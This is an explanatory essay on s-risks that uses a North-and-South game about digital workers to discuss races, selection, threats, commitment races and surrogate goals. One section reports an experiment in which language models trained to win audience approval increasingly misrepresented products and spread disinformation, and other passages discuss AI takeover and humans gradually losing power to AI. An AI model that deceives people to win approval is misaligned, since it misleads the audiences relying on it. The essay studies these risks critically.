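Baumann sorts s-risks by cause. In an *incidental* s-risk, the suffering is a by-product of an efficient way to reach some other goal. The people responsible may be indifferent to the suffering, or they may prefer a painless method but be unwilling to make the sacrifices it requires. North and South are an example of the second case, because each electorate dislikes the suffering but won't give up territory to prevent it.

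Digital workers might suffer because suffering makes them useful. Bostrom points out that we can't be sure happy minds would be the most productive; anxious ones might work harder. Robin Hanson expects emulated human brains to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor reply that he gives no reason to expect this if the most productive workers turn out not to be happy ones. They add a hypothesis from psychology that negative emotions push us towards specific responses, such as fleeing, while positive ones help us build general skills and friendships. If so, a planner who wanted workers for fixed tasks might have little reason to give them positive emotions. This is speculative because it applies a theory of human emotions to minds designed from scratch.

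*Agential* s-risks arise when somebody wants to cause harm, for example out of sadism, hatred or revenge, or to carry out a threat. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the creators of the first superintelligent AI instruct it to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. The AI would obey, and the division would look fair to everyone who received a share. But Sotala and Gloor think it is practically certain that some owners would use theirs for cruelty. Even if only one in a million of eight billion people did so, there would be 8,000 such planets or galaxies.

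A *natural* s-risk involves no powerful agent. For example, hunger, disease and predation might be common among animals on many planets. If human settlers brought the animals there, Baumann would call the s-risk incidental instead. He worries least about natural s-risks, because astronomers have found no life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on this scale.

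Baumann presents all these cases as informed guesses. Medieval scholars could not have foreseen the atomic bomb, and he thinks the s-risks anyone can now describe may be a small fraction of the total.

### Can happiness outweigh torment?

Sotala and Gloor argue that nearly every plausible moral view gives some reason to prevent s-risks. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, would prefer a universe without torment. People who believe in rights can object that the victims have no way to escape. Prioritarians, who think benefits matter more when they go to those who are worse off, would help the people in torment first.

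The disagreement is about how much priority to give to reducing suffering. A classical utilitarian might accept $10^{17}$ tormented lives if a vastly larger number of happy lives could not exist without them. Proponents of suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give much more weight to reducing suffering than to other goals, would often refuse. Some of these views only set a high value of *w*. Others give extreme suffering absolute priority, so that no amount of happiness can make up for it. David Pearce expresses this idea when he denies that any amount of fun could justify the horrors of Auschwitz.

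A finite *w* gives a simple rule. If a fraction *f* of the population is in torment and everyone else flourishes, the future is worse than nothing when

$$f > \frac{1}{1 + w}$$

With *w* at 10,000, about one tormented person in 10,000 is enough to make it better that a population never existed. Under absolute priority, one is enough in a population of any size, so it would be better for $10^{20}$ people never to exist than for one of them to live in torment while the rest flourished. Many people will see this as a good reason to reject absolute priority.

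But classical utilitarianism has trouble here too, because the tormented minority get none of the happiness that is supposed to compensate for their suffering. It's natural to think that happiness can compensate for suffering, since most of us accept some pain for the sake of something we value. But the reason a painful operation is worth having doesn't obviously justify torturing one person for the enjoyment of a thousand others.

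Some suffering-focused views rest on a different idea, that we should make people happy but have no comparable duty to make happy people. On this view, nobody misses out if a happy person never exists, but a miserable person who does exist has a complaint. This fits many people's intuitions about having children but is hard to turn into a consistent theory. Greaves has called it remarkably difficult to formulate any acceptable account on which adding people is neutral. The versions that avoid the problem imply that adding a life is bad if it contains any suffering or frustrated desire, and neutral otherwise.

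The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that reducing s-risks is a robust choice for someone who is unsure which moral view is right, because moral views disagree about what makes a future good but mostly agree that severe suffering is bad. That seems a fair argument for putting some effort into reducing s-risks, but a weaker one for making them the top priority, because for people who expect a very good future, human extinction would also be a great loss.

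### Why preventing extinction could raise or lower s-risk

Humans can't spread suffering through space if they are extinct, so their survival makes some s-risks possible. But extinction doesn't always leave the universe empty. Let *p* be the chance that humanity survives, *s* the chance of an s-risk coming true if it does, and *r* the chance of one coming true if it does not. The total chance is

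$$ps + (1 - p)r$$

Raising *p* therefore increases s-risk if *s* is greater than *r*, and reduces it if *r* is greater than *s*.

After a pandemic that killed everyone, *r* would be close to zero, because nothing left on Earth could cause suffering on an astronomical scale. Preventing the pandemic would increase the chance of an s-risk, even though it would also save everyone alive and make a flourishing future possible. After an AI takeover, *r* might be larger than *s*, because an AI that didn't care about suffering could build vast numbers of suffering workers or run simulations full of conscious beings. Keeping such an AI from taking control could reduce both existential risk and s-risk.

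AI alignment could also either lower or raise the risk of astronomical suffering. If humans stay in control and care about other minds, they have reason to prevent the suffering that an indifferent AI would cause. But an attempt to give an AI human values might only nearly succeed. Sotala and Gloor recall that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to values like these might preserve suffering that an AI with wholly alien goals would have no reason to create.

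One argument for preventing extinction is that survivors could think more carefully about ethics and then correct their mistakes. The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that this opportunity may already be gone in futures with s-risks, because AI has disempowered humans or settlers have spread too far apart to coordinate. The argument for preventing extinction is therefore stronger if people can postpone lock-in until they have done this thinking.

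None of this is a reason to want extinction. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for work that reduces one risk without raising the other. Fewer arms races, for instance, should reduce both risks.

### Futures between excellent and worthless

Bostrom suggested Maxipok, a rule of thumb to maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If *w* is fairly small, the civilisation with the tormented minority is OK by this standard, so Maxipok gives no reason to help the minority. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the rule depends on a strong assumption called Dichotomy, which is that almost all futures are either extremely good or nearly worthless and that nothing we do can lead to an outcome in between.

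The paper divides the benefit of an action *x*, compared with doing nothing useful (*b*), into two parts:

$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b)$$

Here *P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The left-hand term is the value the action adds by making catastrophe less likely, and the right-hand term is the value it adds by improving futures without a catastrophe.

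Suppose that a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 per cent to zero, but would also make the future 5 per cent worse for ever by locking in authoritarian control. If the future is otherwise worth 100, the lower extinction risk adds 1 to its expected value and the authoritarian control subtracts 5. Under maxipok, the government would still be the better choice because it reduces extinction risk.

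In the same formula, with *w* at 100, the civilisation with the tormented minority is worth 89.9, compared with 100 without the torment. If the torment is otherwise certain, preventing it gains about 10, while removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction gains only 0.9. If the torment has just a 1 per cent chance of happening, preventing it gains about 0.1, while removing the extinction risk gains about 1. S-risks can therefore matter a great deal even in futures that avoid existential catastrophe, but how much depends on their probability.

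This formula has its own flaw. It treats every existential catastrophe as worth zero, so replacing a permanent hell with a painless extinction would count as no improvement. The paper corrects for this elsewhere by discussing futures with negative value.

One of the three main arguments for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually reach a near-best future. But an immortal dictator might learn what is morally right and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of changing his mind.

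Another view is that goodness has an upper limit, so most civilisations that survive will come close to it. But badness doesn't seem to have a matching limit. If the solar system were filled with beings in excruciating pain, having ten times as many of them would seem about ten times as bad. If goodness has a low limit and badness has none, the risk of a terrible future can outweigh everything else. The paper calculates that if a happy population living on and around Earth is already close to the best possible, human survival has negative expected value once the chance of someone filling all the accessible star systems with suffering exceeds about 1 in $10^{22}$. The paper treats this as a problem for the view that goodness has a low limit.

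A third argument is that the best possible use of resources might be thousands of times better than almost any other, which would make everything short of it comparatively worthless. The evidence is mixed, and the paper leaves the question open. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

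Even if the best uses are that much better, groups with different values may divide up space. One region could be wonderful and its neighbour monstrous, and the value of the whole would depend on how much space each group held. This seems the most convincing reply to Dichotomy, and it applies directly to a world like that of North and South. It also means that some seemingly modest decisions made before settlement begins, such as who gets which share, could affect the amount of suffering for a very long time.

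A defender of Maxipok could answer that a rule of thumb doesn't have to be right every time. Preventing extinction is also easier to agree on than choosing which values should shape the future. That is a reasonable defence of the rule as practical advice, but it doesn't make the tormented minority less important.

### How likely are s-risks?

Most published judgements of how likely s-risks are compare them with extinction. Sotala and Gloor consider s-risks roughly as likely as extinction, while the Center on Long-Term Risk says that the worst s-risks seem much less likely. Both could be right, because the worst s-risks are only a subset, but neither gives a number. Baumann leaves the question open. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction, but that includes the lock-in of good futures.

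Sotala and Gloor base their view on general arguments. Competition can force people to sacrifice their values or lose to those who do. A good life needs many things to go right, and one failure can spoil it. Bad events also tend to affect people more than good ones. On average, people never fully recover from disability or widowhood, while the happiness gained from a marriage or a new job fades almost completely. These arguments make widespread suffering more plausible, but they don't establish how probable it is. The last argument concerns minds that evolved, and engineers might build digital minds differently.

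One argument for optimism is Ben West's claim that people who tolerate cruelty are generally "not evil, just lazy". If growing meat from cells became cheaper than raising animals, the same laziness would lead them to choose the kinder method. The dilemma in the story of North and South would also disappear if a painless worker were just as productive. West grants that in other cases the most efficient option could still involve suffering.

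Carl Shulman suggests that future civilisations may devote some resources to producing as much pleasure, or as much suffering, as possible per unit of energy. Even a slight preference for kindness could then produce far more happiness than suffering overall. This makes a future dominated by suffering less likely, but a minority could still be tormented. Sotala and Gloor think that deliberately optimised suffering would make that more likely.

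The definition requires an enormous amount of suffering, but in a large enough population, the share of minds that would have to suffer could be tiny. If one star really could support $10^{25}$ minds, then $10^{17}$ tormented minds would be one in a hundred million. The objection that no plausible future could meet the definition therefore depends on whether such populations will exist and whether digital minds can suffer, and nobody has a reliable probability for either.

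A long enough lock-in could also make up for a smaller population. Suppose a regime lasted a million years on Earth, with ten billion people alive at a time, each living a miserable life of a hundred years. That would be $10^{14}$ miserable lives, about a thousand for every human who has lived so far, even without digital minds or space settlement. But if we also count the animals that have suffered over hundreds of millions of years, even this regime might not reach the threshold.

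## Coordination failure between rival groups: races and threats

Sotala and Gloor took s-risks seriously partly because competition can force people to give up their values or lose to those who do. In his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander called this process Moloch, after an ancient god to whom worshippers supposedly sacrificed children in return for victory in war. He uses the name for competitive or social pressures that produce results no participant wants.

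### How competition uses up shared values

One of Alexander's examples is an island of rats. The first arrivals have plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They breed until food runs short, and then a group that gives up art to forage all day loses fewer of its young. Its descendants gradually replace the artists, even if no rat dislikes art. Eventually every surviving rat forages all day, so no group has an advantage over any other, and the art is gone.

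The same thing can happen whenever competitors get a chance to trade something they all value for an advantage. Those who take the chance do better, and the rest copy them or disappear. In the end everyone is back in the same relative position but worse off. (Alexander also applies the name to a country whose citizens give themselves electric shocks for fear of one another, which involves no competition.)

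Most of the world isn't this bad, and Alexander offers four explanations. Spare resources leave room for things that don't help anyone compete. Physical limits make some cruelty unprofitable, since a starved slave works badly. Many competitions reward pleasing people, so a coffee plantation may lose customers if it poisons them or workers if it underpays them. Governments, customs and contracts also let people coordinate. He expects technology to weaken all four. For instance, a plantation with coffee-picking robots would no longer need to attract workers.

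Digital workers would have even less protection than the coffee pickers. If they can't resign and their owners can copy them at will, nobody has to please them, and copying could also use up the spare resources. The remaining protections would be physical limits and coordination. If suffering doesn't reduce the workers' output, only coordination would protect them.

### A race between two democracies

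The payoff table for North and South simply assumed that using the workers wins territory. A small difference in growth is enough to produce that advantage. Suppose both regions start with equal economies that grow by 30 per cent a year, and that protecting digital workers from suffering costs 10 per cent of output. If growth comes from reinvesting output, a region that protects its workers grows by 27 per cent instead. After *t* years, the unprotected economy is larger than the protected one by a factor of

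$$\left(\frac{1.30}{1.27}\right)^t$$

After one year the factor is only 1.024, but after 30 years it is about 2.

Each region's voters choose a policy at the start, and an aligned AI carries it out. After 30 years the regions divide new territory worth 90 points in proportion to the size of their economies. Voters then deduct one point for every five points' worth of territory, in either region, where workers suffer. If only North neglects its workers, it gets 60 points of territory and South gets 30, and each deducts 12. North's score comes first:

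| | South protects | South neglects |
|---|---|---|
| **North protects** | 45, 45 | 18, 48 |
| **North neglects** | 48, 18 | 27, 27 |

North does better by neglecting its workers no matter what South does, and the same is true for South. So mutual neglect is the only Nash equilibrium, though all the voters would prefer mutual protection.

This depends on how long the race lasts. If the regions divide the territory within about 14 years, the advantage is too small to matter and both protect their workers. Between 14 and 22 years, each region protects its workers only if it expects the other to do the same, so a trustworthy promise would be enough to protect both groups. The dilemma appears after about 22 years, but it would take about 220 years to appear if protection cost 1 per cent of output. Finding a cheap way to prevent the suffering could therefore do as much good as changing the voters'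 minds.

Lock-in makes the race more dangerous because rivals can no longer respond to each other. If each region could see the other's policy and change its own every year, a region that stopped protecting its workers would gain a lead of only 2.4 per cent before the other followed, which would not make up for the extra suffering. The danger is greatest when policies are secret or fixed in advance, as they might be for settlers who have already left.

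A similar point applies if the whole contest repeats. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe the "grim trigger" strategy, under which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. Let γ be the chance that there will be another round. With the payoffs above, grim trigger sustains protection if

$$\gamma \geq \frac{48 - 45}{48 - 27} = \frac{1}{7}$$

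So even a modest chance of meeting again is enough, but after a lock-in there is none.

The two regions' goals don't have to differ much. In another game from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two AIs provide a service together. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7, and the service is only as good as the worse half. Each AI scores the overall quality plus a bonus, which is 4 for the one that chose lower, or 2 each if they tie. If both choose 7, each scores 9, but an AI that drops to 6 alone scores 10. From any tie above zero, undercutting by one step gains a point, so the only equilibrium is zero quality, where each AI scores 2. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that each AI could be perfectly aligned with a different part of humanity. However, Monica Capra and colleagues (1999), in *Anomalous Behavior in a Traveler's Dilemma?*, found that human players often chose numbers near the top of the range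 when undercutting earned them little.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he assumes that people are completely selfish, and suggests that the outcome would be different if they were only 95 per cent selfish. One way to test this is to let each region's voters add 5 per cent of the other region's score to their own. With the scores in the table above, each region would still do better by neglecting the workers. At just over 11 per cent, mutual protection becomes stable, because neither region gains by abandoning it. Mutual neglect also remains stable until the figure reaches about 43 per cent, so restoring cooperation takes much more goodwill than preserving it.

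### Selection

Suppose that North protects its workers on principle, whatever South does, and that nothing stops either economy from growing. Because South grows faster, North has a third of the combined economy after 30 years, about 9 per cent after 100 and less than 1 per cent after 200. By then, almost all workers are unprotected, even though North's voters never changed their minds. Unlike a race, which changes what people choose, selection produces this result by changing who has most of the resources.

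Bostrom (2004), in *The future of human evolution*, describes futures in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent organisation while gradually eliminating everything we care about. In one of them, uploaded human minds hand more and more of their thinking to efficient specialised programs, until nobody conscious is left. If evolution tends in this direction, he thinks the only way to avoid disaster is a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Bostrom presents these scenarios to undermine the confident belief that evolution leads to good things, not to predict what will happen, and says there is no strong reason for or against the assumption they depend on.

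A future without consciousness would be an existential catastrophe, but it would contain no suffering. The selection argument gives a reason to expect competition to eliminate whatever provides no advantage, which could include misery as well as joy. Concluding that there is an s-risk also requires assuming that suffering minds would outcompete both happy minds and unconscious machines.

In a 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a world where people have solved technical alignment and human labour is obsolete. He suggests that values such as consciousness, beauty and the prevention of suffering might still lose to "locust-like" values that favour growth and power for their own sake.

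A common reply is that good people can copy the locusts, growing just as fast and then spending the proceeds on what they care about once the race is over. This works well for art, which can wait, but badly for digital workers, because they suffer during the growth. North would have to neglect its workers for 30 years to be able to protect them afterwards. If it could then keep its promise, the suffering would at least end with the race. The suffering would go on indefinitely only if the race did too, or if lock-in fixed how the regions treat the workers as well as how much territory each region holds.

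Opinions differ on how much would be lost. In the discussion of Carlsmith's talk, one commenter guessed that leaving the locusts unchecked would cut the future's expected value by about 20 per cent, but thought that serious precautions would be necessary if defenders did not have a sufficient advantage in space. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) similarly says that without coordination, everyone must spend a fraction of their resources on military and economic competitiveness to avoid losing to rivals. That is much less than a total loss. Alexander's rats lose all their art because they live at the edge of starvation, and a region that could safely hold its territory would not be in that position.

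### Gradual disempowerment

So far the voters have kept control of their AIs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition could take that control away without any AI rebelling. Economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people steer them deliberately, such as by voting, and partly because they can't run without people. American workers receive about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the US economy. A government that needs its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them reasonably content.

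AI could remove that reason. Firms that insist on close human oversight would lose to firms that move faster by letting AI make decisions. Employers also have a reason to replace people with AI because minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes have few equivalents for AI systems. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. People might notice this and object, but Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies that benefit to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

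In the milder version, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

If they are right, North and South may be under "democratic control" in name only. Their voters might keep the right to protect digital workers but depend on AI companies for income and for information about those workers. The paper is about humans losing power and possibly dying out, however, rather than about digital suffering. An economy run without regard for people could be full of suffering or have none, depending on what its machines are like.

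Being useful has also done little to protect many humans and animals. Slaves were useful to their owners, and so are farmed chickens. Being useful helps those who can strike, resign or vote. This somewhat weakens the contrast with the past, but it makes the outlook worse for digital workers, who would be useful without having any of those powers.

### What would end the competition

A dominant power or a binding treaty could end the race by making both regions protect their workers, which would raise both scores in the table from 27 to 45. Alexander hopes that a superintelligent AI with human values will stop such competition.

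The problem with relying on a dominant power is that some group must first become dominant, and if it does so by winning the race, it will probably be the group that gave up the most to win. It could still become kind afterwards, but no rival could force it to. A treaty avoids this problem if the regions sign it while they are still roughly equal.

AI might make such treaties easier. Conitzer and Oesterheld discuss programs that read each other's code before acting. One such program cooperates 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two of these meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until the 1 per cent chance comes up in one of the simulations and it cooperates. Each program above it then copies that choice, so both cooperate. If South replaced its program with one that always neglects the workers, its expected score would fall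 from 45 to about 27, because North's program would nearly always copy it.

South would still need proof that North was running the program it had published. The two sides could also fail to reach a good equilibrium even if one exists. Conitzer and Oesterheld report that standard learning algorithms tend to settle on mutual defection even in games where cooperation is also stable. They also describe disarmament in small, verifiable steps that never give either side a reason to stop, but such a sequence doesn't always exist. Cooperation among many players can also be fragile. In Moon and Conitzer's model of a social network, everyone could sustain cooperation at first, but after a gradual change in conditions, no one could.

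Competition can also remove cruelty. A region that spent a tenth of its output on tormenting people for fun would fall behind just as a region that spent it on protecting them would. If calm workers produced more than distressed ones, the race would push both regions to treat their workers more kindly. This is a good reason to doubt that competition would fill the future with pointless torture, but it doesn't rule out suffering that raises output or that someone can use as a threat.

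### Language models that compete for approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each of three tasks, the model wrote competing messages about the same real product, political candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the message they preferred. One method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model on the winning message. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

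The trained models then competed against their original versions on new material. In the table, a gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55 per cent of the time instead of 50. The last two columns give the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresenting the product or spreading disinformation.

| Task | Model and training | Gain (points) | Deceptive before (%) | Deceptive after (%) |
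|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.91 | 1.43 |
| Sales | Qwen, text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 2.28 | 2.41 |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.41 | 5.70 | 6.97 |
| Elections | Qwen, text feedback | 3.04 | 5.70 | 7.23 |
| Elections | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 4.16 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
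| Elections | Llama, text feedback | 4.87 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Social media | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 5.44 | 1.66 | 3.97 |
| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.51 | 1.66 | 4.79 |
| Social media | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 2.82 | 7.78 | 6.64 |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | 2.43 | 7.78 | 5.53 |

Deception rose in ten of the twelve runs, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. A social media post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. Populist rhetoric increased in every run of the election task, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour increased in every social media run.

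The link between winning and lying is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Qwen gained almost nothing in sales, yet its misrepresentation rate rose by 57 per cent with rejection fine-tuning and by 40 per cent with text feedback. Llama gained on social media while becoming more honest. The abstract also pairs figures from different runs. Its 6.3 per cent gain in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but its 14 per cent rise in deception comes from Llama with text feedback, which gained 5.9 per cent in sales.

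In one comparison of sales pitches, human judges preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, which suggests the gains weren't just a quirk of the simulated customers. Human judges didn't do the same check for elections or social media.

The experiment shows that rewarding a model for winning approval can make it less likely to follow other instructions. Competition could therefore damage the alignment assumed in the story of North and South. The experiment is a less direct test of Moloch, because it had no rival developers who watched each other and gave up a safeguard in response. It also provides very little evidence about suffering, since the harm was deception, most messages remained honest, and no one in the simulation had to choose between winning and sparing a mind from pain.

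### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A policy change at Anthropic comes closer to a real race. The company had pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

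This fits the payoff table. A developer that is far ahead can pause for a while and stay ahead, but one that is level with its rivals loses ground if it pauses. Anthropic could reasonably argue that pausing alone would only leave the most advanced AI to less careful companies. But if every developer reasons that way, none pauses, even if all would prefer a general pause. The proposals made later in 2026 to slow AI development therefore relied partly on coordination.

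One company's policy can't show how often this happens. Competition may not have been the only cause, because the rewrite changed other things too. The lost safeguard was meant to prevent dangerous AI rather than to protect digital minds. Still, the case is discouraging for voters who hope that a promise made early in a race will protect digital workers later.

### Why rational parties fail to reach a deal

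In a race, each side damages a shared value to get ahead. Rivals can also hurt each other directly, though their reason for doing so is less obvious. Suppose North and South dispute territory worth 100. If they fight, North has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 15 in the war whoever wins. North expects 45 from fighting and South expects 25. Any peaceful division that gives North between 45 and 75 leaves both at least as well off as fighting would.

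In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon first explains why states nevertheless fight by pointing to private information. Suppose North might secretly be stronger, with an 80 per cent chance of winning, and would then accept nothing below 65. North can't convince South by saying so, because a weaker North would make the same claim. South can offer 65 and keep 35 for certain, or offer 45 and hope that North is weak. If South thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that North is weak, the low offer is worth 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 5 = 40 to South on average, which is more than 35. South therefore rationally makes the low offer and accepts a 30 per cent risk of war.

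Fearon's second explanation is that one side may be unable to make a binding promise. Suppose North's chance of winning will soon rise from 60 to 90 per cent. North could then get at least 75 by fighting, so South could not count on keeping more than 25, whatever North promises now. South expects 25 from fighting today. It may well fight before North grows stronger, even though a binding promise from North would have spared both sides a war. Rapid progress in AI could make such shifts in power larger and quicker.

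The stakes may also be hard to divide if, for example, only one constitution can govern a joint settlement project. Fearon gives this explanation less weight, because people can usually compensate the loser or draw lots. A lottery with a 60 per cent chance for North would be better for both sides than war. But a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result, so it also depends on commitment.

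Alignment doesn't remove any of these obstacles. An AI that obeys North will conceal what North tells it to. Clarke and Whittlestone describe how AI could help by rewarding truthful exchange of information and providing better languages for writing commitments. They also warn that it could make attacks harder to trace and military decisions harder to explain, which would add to the uncertainty that causes wars.

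### Threats to cause suffering

A threat to create suffering minds is more worrying than a war between powerful regions, because the threatener chooses the suffering for its effect on the other side. War would be terrible, but it need not create astronomical suffering. For example, South might tell North to hand over some territory or else South's machines will run vast numbers of minds in agony. South's voters may hate the idea and still approve the threat, because they expect North to give in.

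If North refuses, South has nothing to gain by going ahead. The threat is therefore credible only if South has a reputation to protect or has already bound its machines to act. Now let the demand be worth *d* to South, let carrying out the threat cost *c*, and let *y* be the chance that North yields. The threat pays on average if

$$y > \frac{c}{c + d}$$

With *d* at 10 and *c* at 1, South gains on average if North yields more than one time in eleven. Even if North refused nine times in ten, and each refusal led to agony, South would still gain on average by making the threat. When digital suffering takes few resources to create, such threats are more tempting, and people are also more likely to make threats that fail.

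North might refuse because it thinks South is bluffing, or because it can't meet the demand. It might also have a policy of never giving in, so that nobody has a reason to threaten it. If South knows about the policy in time and believes it, *y* is zero and the threat is pointless. But South may not know, or may already have committed itself to the threat.

In a race, voters who care enough about digital minds will protect them even if they lose territory, which removes the dilemma. But when a rival makes threats, the more voters care, the more they would give up to prevent suffering, and the better a target they become. Making people kinder therefore won't solve the problem on its own, unless the people who make the threats become kinder too.

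### The commitment race

Each side wants to commit first. If South visibly binds itself to carry out its threat, North may have to give in, but if North visibly binds itself to refuse, South has no reason to make the threat. In *The Commitment Races Problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo describes how this gives the parties an incentive to commit early, before they have thought carefully or learnt what the others have done, and how incompatible commitments can lead to disaster.

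Suppose each region can stay flexible or bind itself to a tough demand. If both stay flexible, each gets 5. If only one commits, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both commit, they carry out their threats and each gets −20. When neither can see the other's choice, in one equilibrium each commits with a probability of 8 per cent, so both commit, and disaster follows, in 0.64 per cent of cases.

The risk is small in any one dispute, but it adds up over many, and a single disaster could be permanent. The risk should be lower if the parties can see each other's commitments or make their own conditional, as with programs that read each other's code. Careful parties could also leave themselves a way to reconsider, but that makes a threat less frightening, so a party that wants to win the dispute might refuse.

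### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

In *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* (2018), Baumann proposes trying to make threats harmless instead of preventing them. North could give its AI a second goal, such as preventing anyone from displaying a certain meaningless pattern, and have it respond to threats against this goal exactly as it would to threats of torture. South then gains as much by threatening to display the pattern as by threatening torture. If negotiations fail, South displays the pattern, which causes no suffering.

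This works only if South believes that North's AI really treats the two threats alike. If South suspects a trick, it will go back to threatening torture. And if displaying the pattern takes far fewer resources than running the suffering minds, the inequality above implies that South will find more threats worth making. The surrogate should therefore take only slightly fewer resources, so that South prefers it but isn't encouraged to make extra threats.

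Surrogate goals are one example of a wider idea, which Oesterheld and Conitzer develop in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). People who delegate a negotiation to AI agents change the agents' instructions so that, however the original negotiation would have ended, everyone is at least as well off under the new instructions. If *a* is the original outcome and *f*(*a*) is the outcome that replaces it, then for every party *i*

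$$u_i(f(a)) \geq u_i(a)$$

This approach is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to predict how the agents will bargain or to agree on what would be fair. In the commitment game, the regions could agree that if both commit, they will carry out a harmless substitute in which each loses 1 instead of 20. The other results stay the same, so agreeing can't leave either region worse off.

The agents must keep behaving as if the disaster would still do 20 units of damage to each region. If they respond to the real damage, they have much less to fear from committing, and each commits a third of the time instead of 8 per cent of the time. Both then commit in 11 per cent of cases. The average damage to each region barely falls, from 0.13 to 0.11, although it no longer includes agony. Reliable alignment would help, because the method needs agents that faithfully follow somewhat unnatural instructions.

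These remedies seem well worth developing because they could prevent the worst results even if bargaining fails. They don't help against someone who wants the suffering for its own sake. They also need to be in place before the first serious threat, which may be difficult in a commitment race.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether groups with different values could trade so that each gets most of what it wants, and it treats threats as one of the main obstacles. Even a small risk that someone carries out a threat could remove much of the expected value of a world where groups trade this way, especially for people who think bad things weigh much more than good ones. For someone who thinks a tormented life is 10,000 times as bad as a flourishing one is good, threats that left one person in 10,000 in torment would cancel out the good of everyone else flourishing.

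Countries outlaw ordinary extortion. North and South could agree to ban extortion between themselves, and both might gain, but they would need a way to enforce the ban on each other.

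## Rules that nearly everyone dislikes and no one can safely break

A world government could end the race between North and South, but a single society with no rivals can also get stuck with rules its members hate. Alexander imagines a country with two rules. The first is that everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks. The second is that all citizens must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks out against one or fails to enforce one. Everybody hates the shocks, but each citizen takes them because the others would kill anyone who refused. Each would also help kill a person who refused, because the others would kill anyone who didn't help.

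Nobody gains from this arrangement, not even the leaders. As long as everyone obeys, there is no violence, and a visitor would see only people shocking themselves, apparently by choice.

One argument in *the axiological treadmill* is that people who forget or refuse the shocks die, so later generations would evolve to want them, much as they want food. It also raises an objection that seems right: evolution would stop once people could barely tolerate the shocks, and they would still suffer a great deal. If the citizens did come to want the shocks, though, the country would have locked in a value rather than a trap.

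Alexander admits that his example is contrived. Game theory can say more exactly when such a rule would last.

### Punishment in repeated games

A group of results called the folk theorem describes what can happen when the same players meet again and again. (Game theorists knew the idea long before anyone published a proof, hence the name.) Roughly, if the players care enough about the future and the game has no known end, almost any possible set of average results can be an equilibrium, provided that each player does better than their minmax value. That value is the worst result the others can force on a player who knows what they are doing and responds as well as possible:

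$$\underline{v}_i = \min_{a_{-i}} \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, a_{-i})$$

As before, $a_i$ is what player $i$ does and $a_{-i}$ is what everyone else does.

*Milder temperature makes a hell stable* considers an example in which a hundred prisoners each have a dial that goes from 30 to 100. In every ten-second round, the temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the hundred dials, and the heat hurts the prisoners without injuring them. They all want to be cooler, and turning one dial from 100 to 30 cools the whole prison by 0.7 degrees, so if there were only one round, everyone would choose 30.

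But suppose the game continues indefinitely and everyone follows this rule: set your dial to 99, unless somebody disobeyed in the last round, in which case set it to 100. The rule also applies during punishment rounds, so if anyone disobeys in one, the others set their dials to 100 in the next round too. The minmax value is 99.3 degrees, because that is what a prisoner gets by choosing 30 while the other 99 choose 100. A constant 99 is slightly better, so the folk theorem allows it.

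A prisoner who is thinking of disobeying for one round faces these temperatures:

| Choice | This round | Next round |
|---|---|---|
| Obey in a normal round | 99 | 99 |
| Choose 30 in a normal round | 98.31 | 100 |
| Obey in a punishment round | 100 | 99 |
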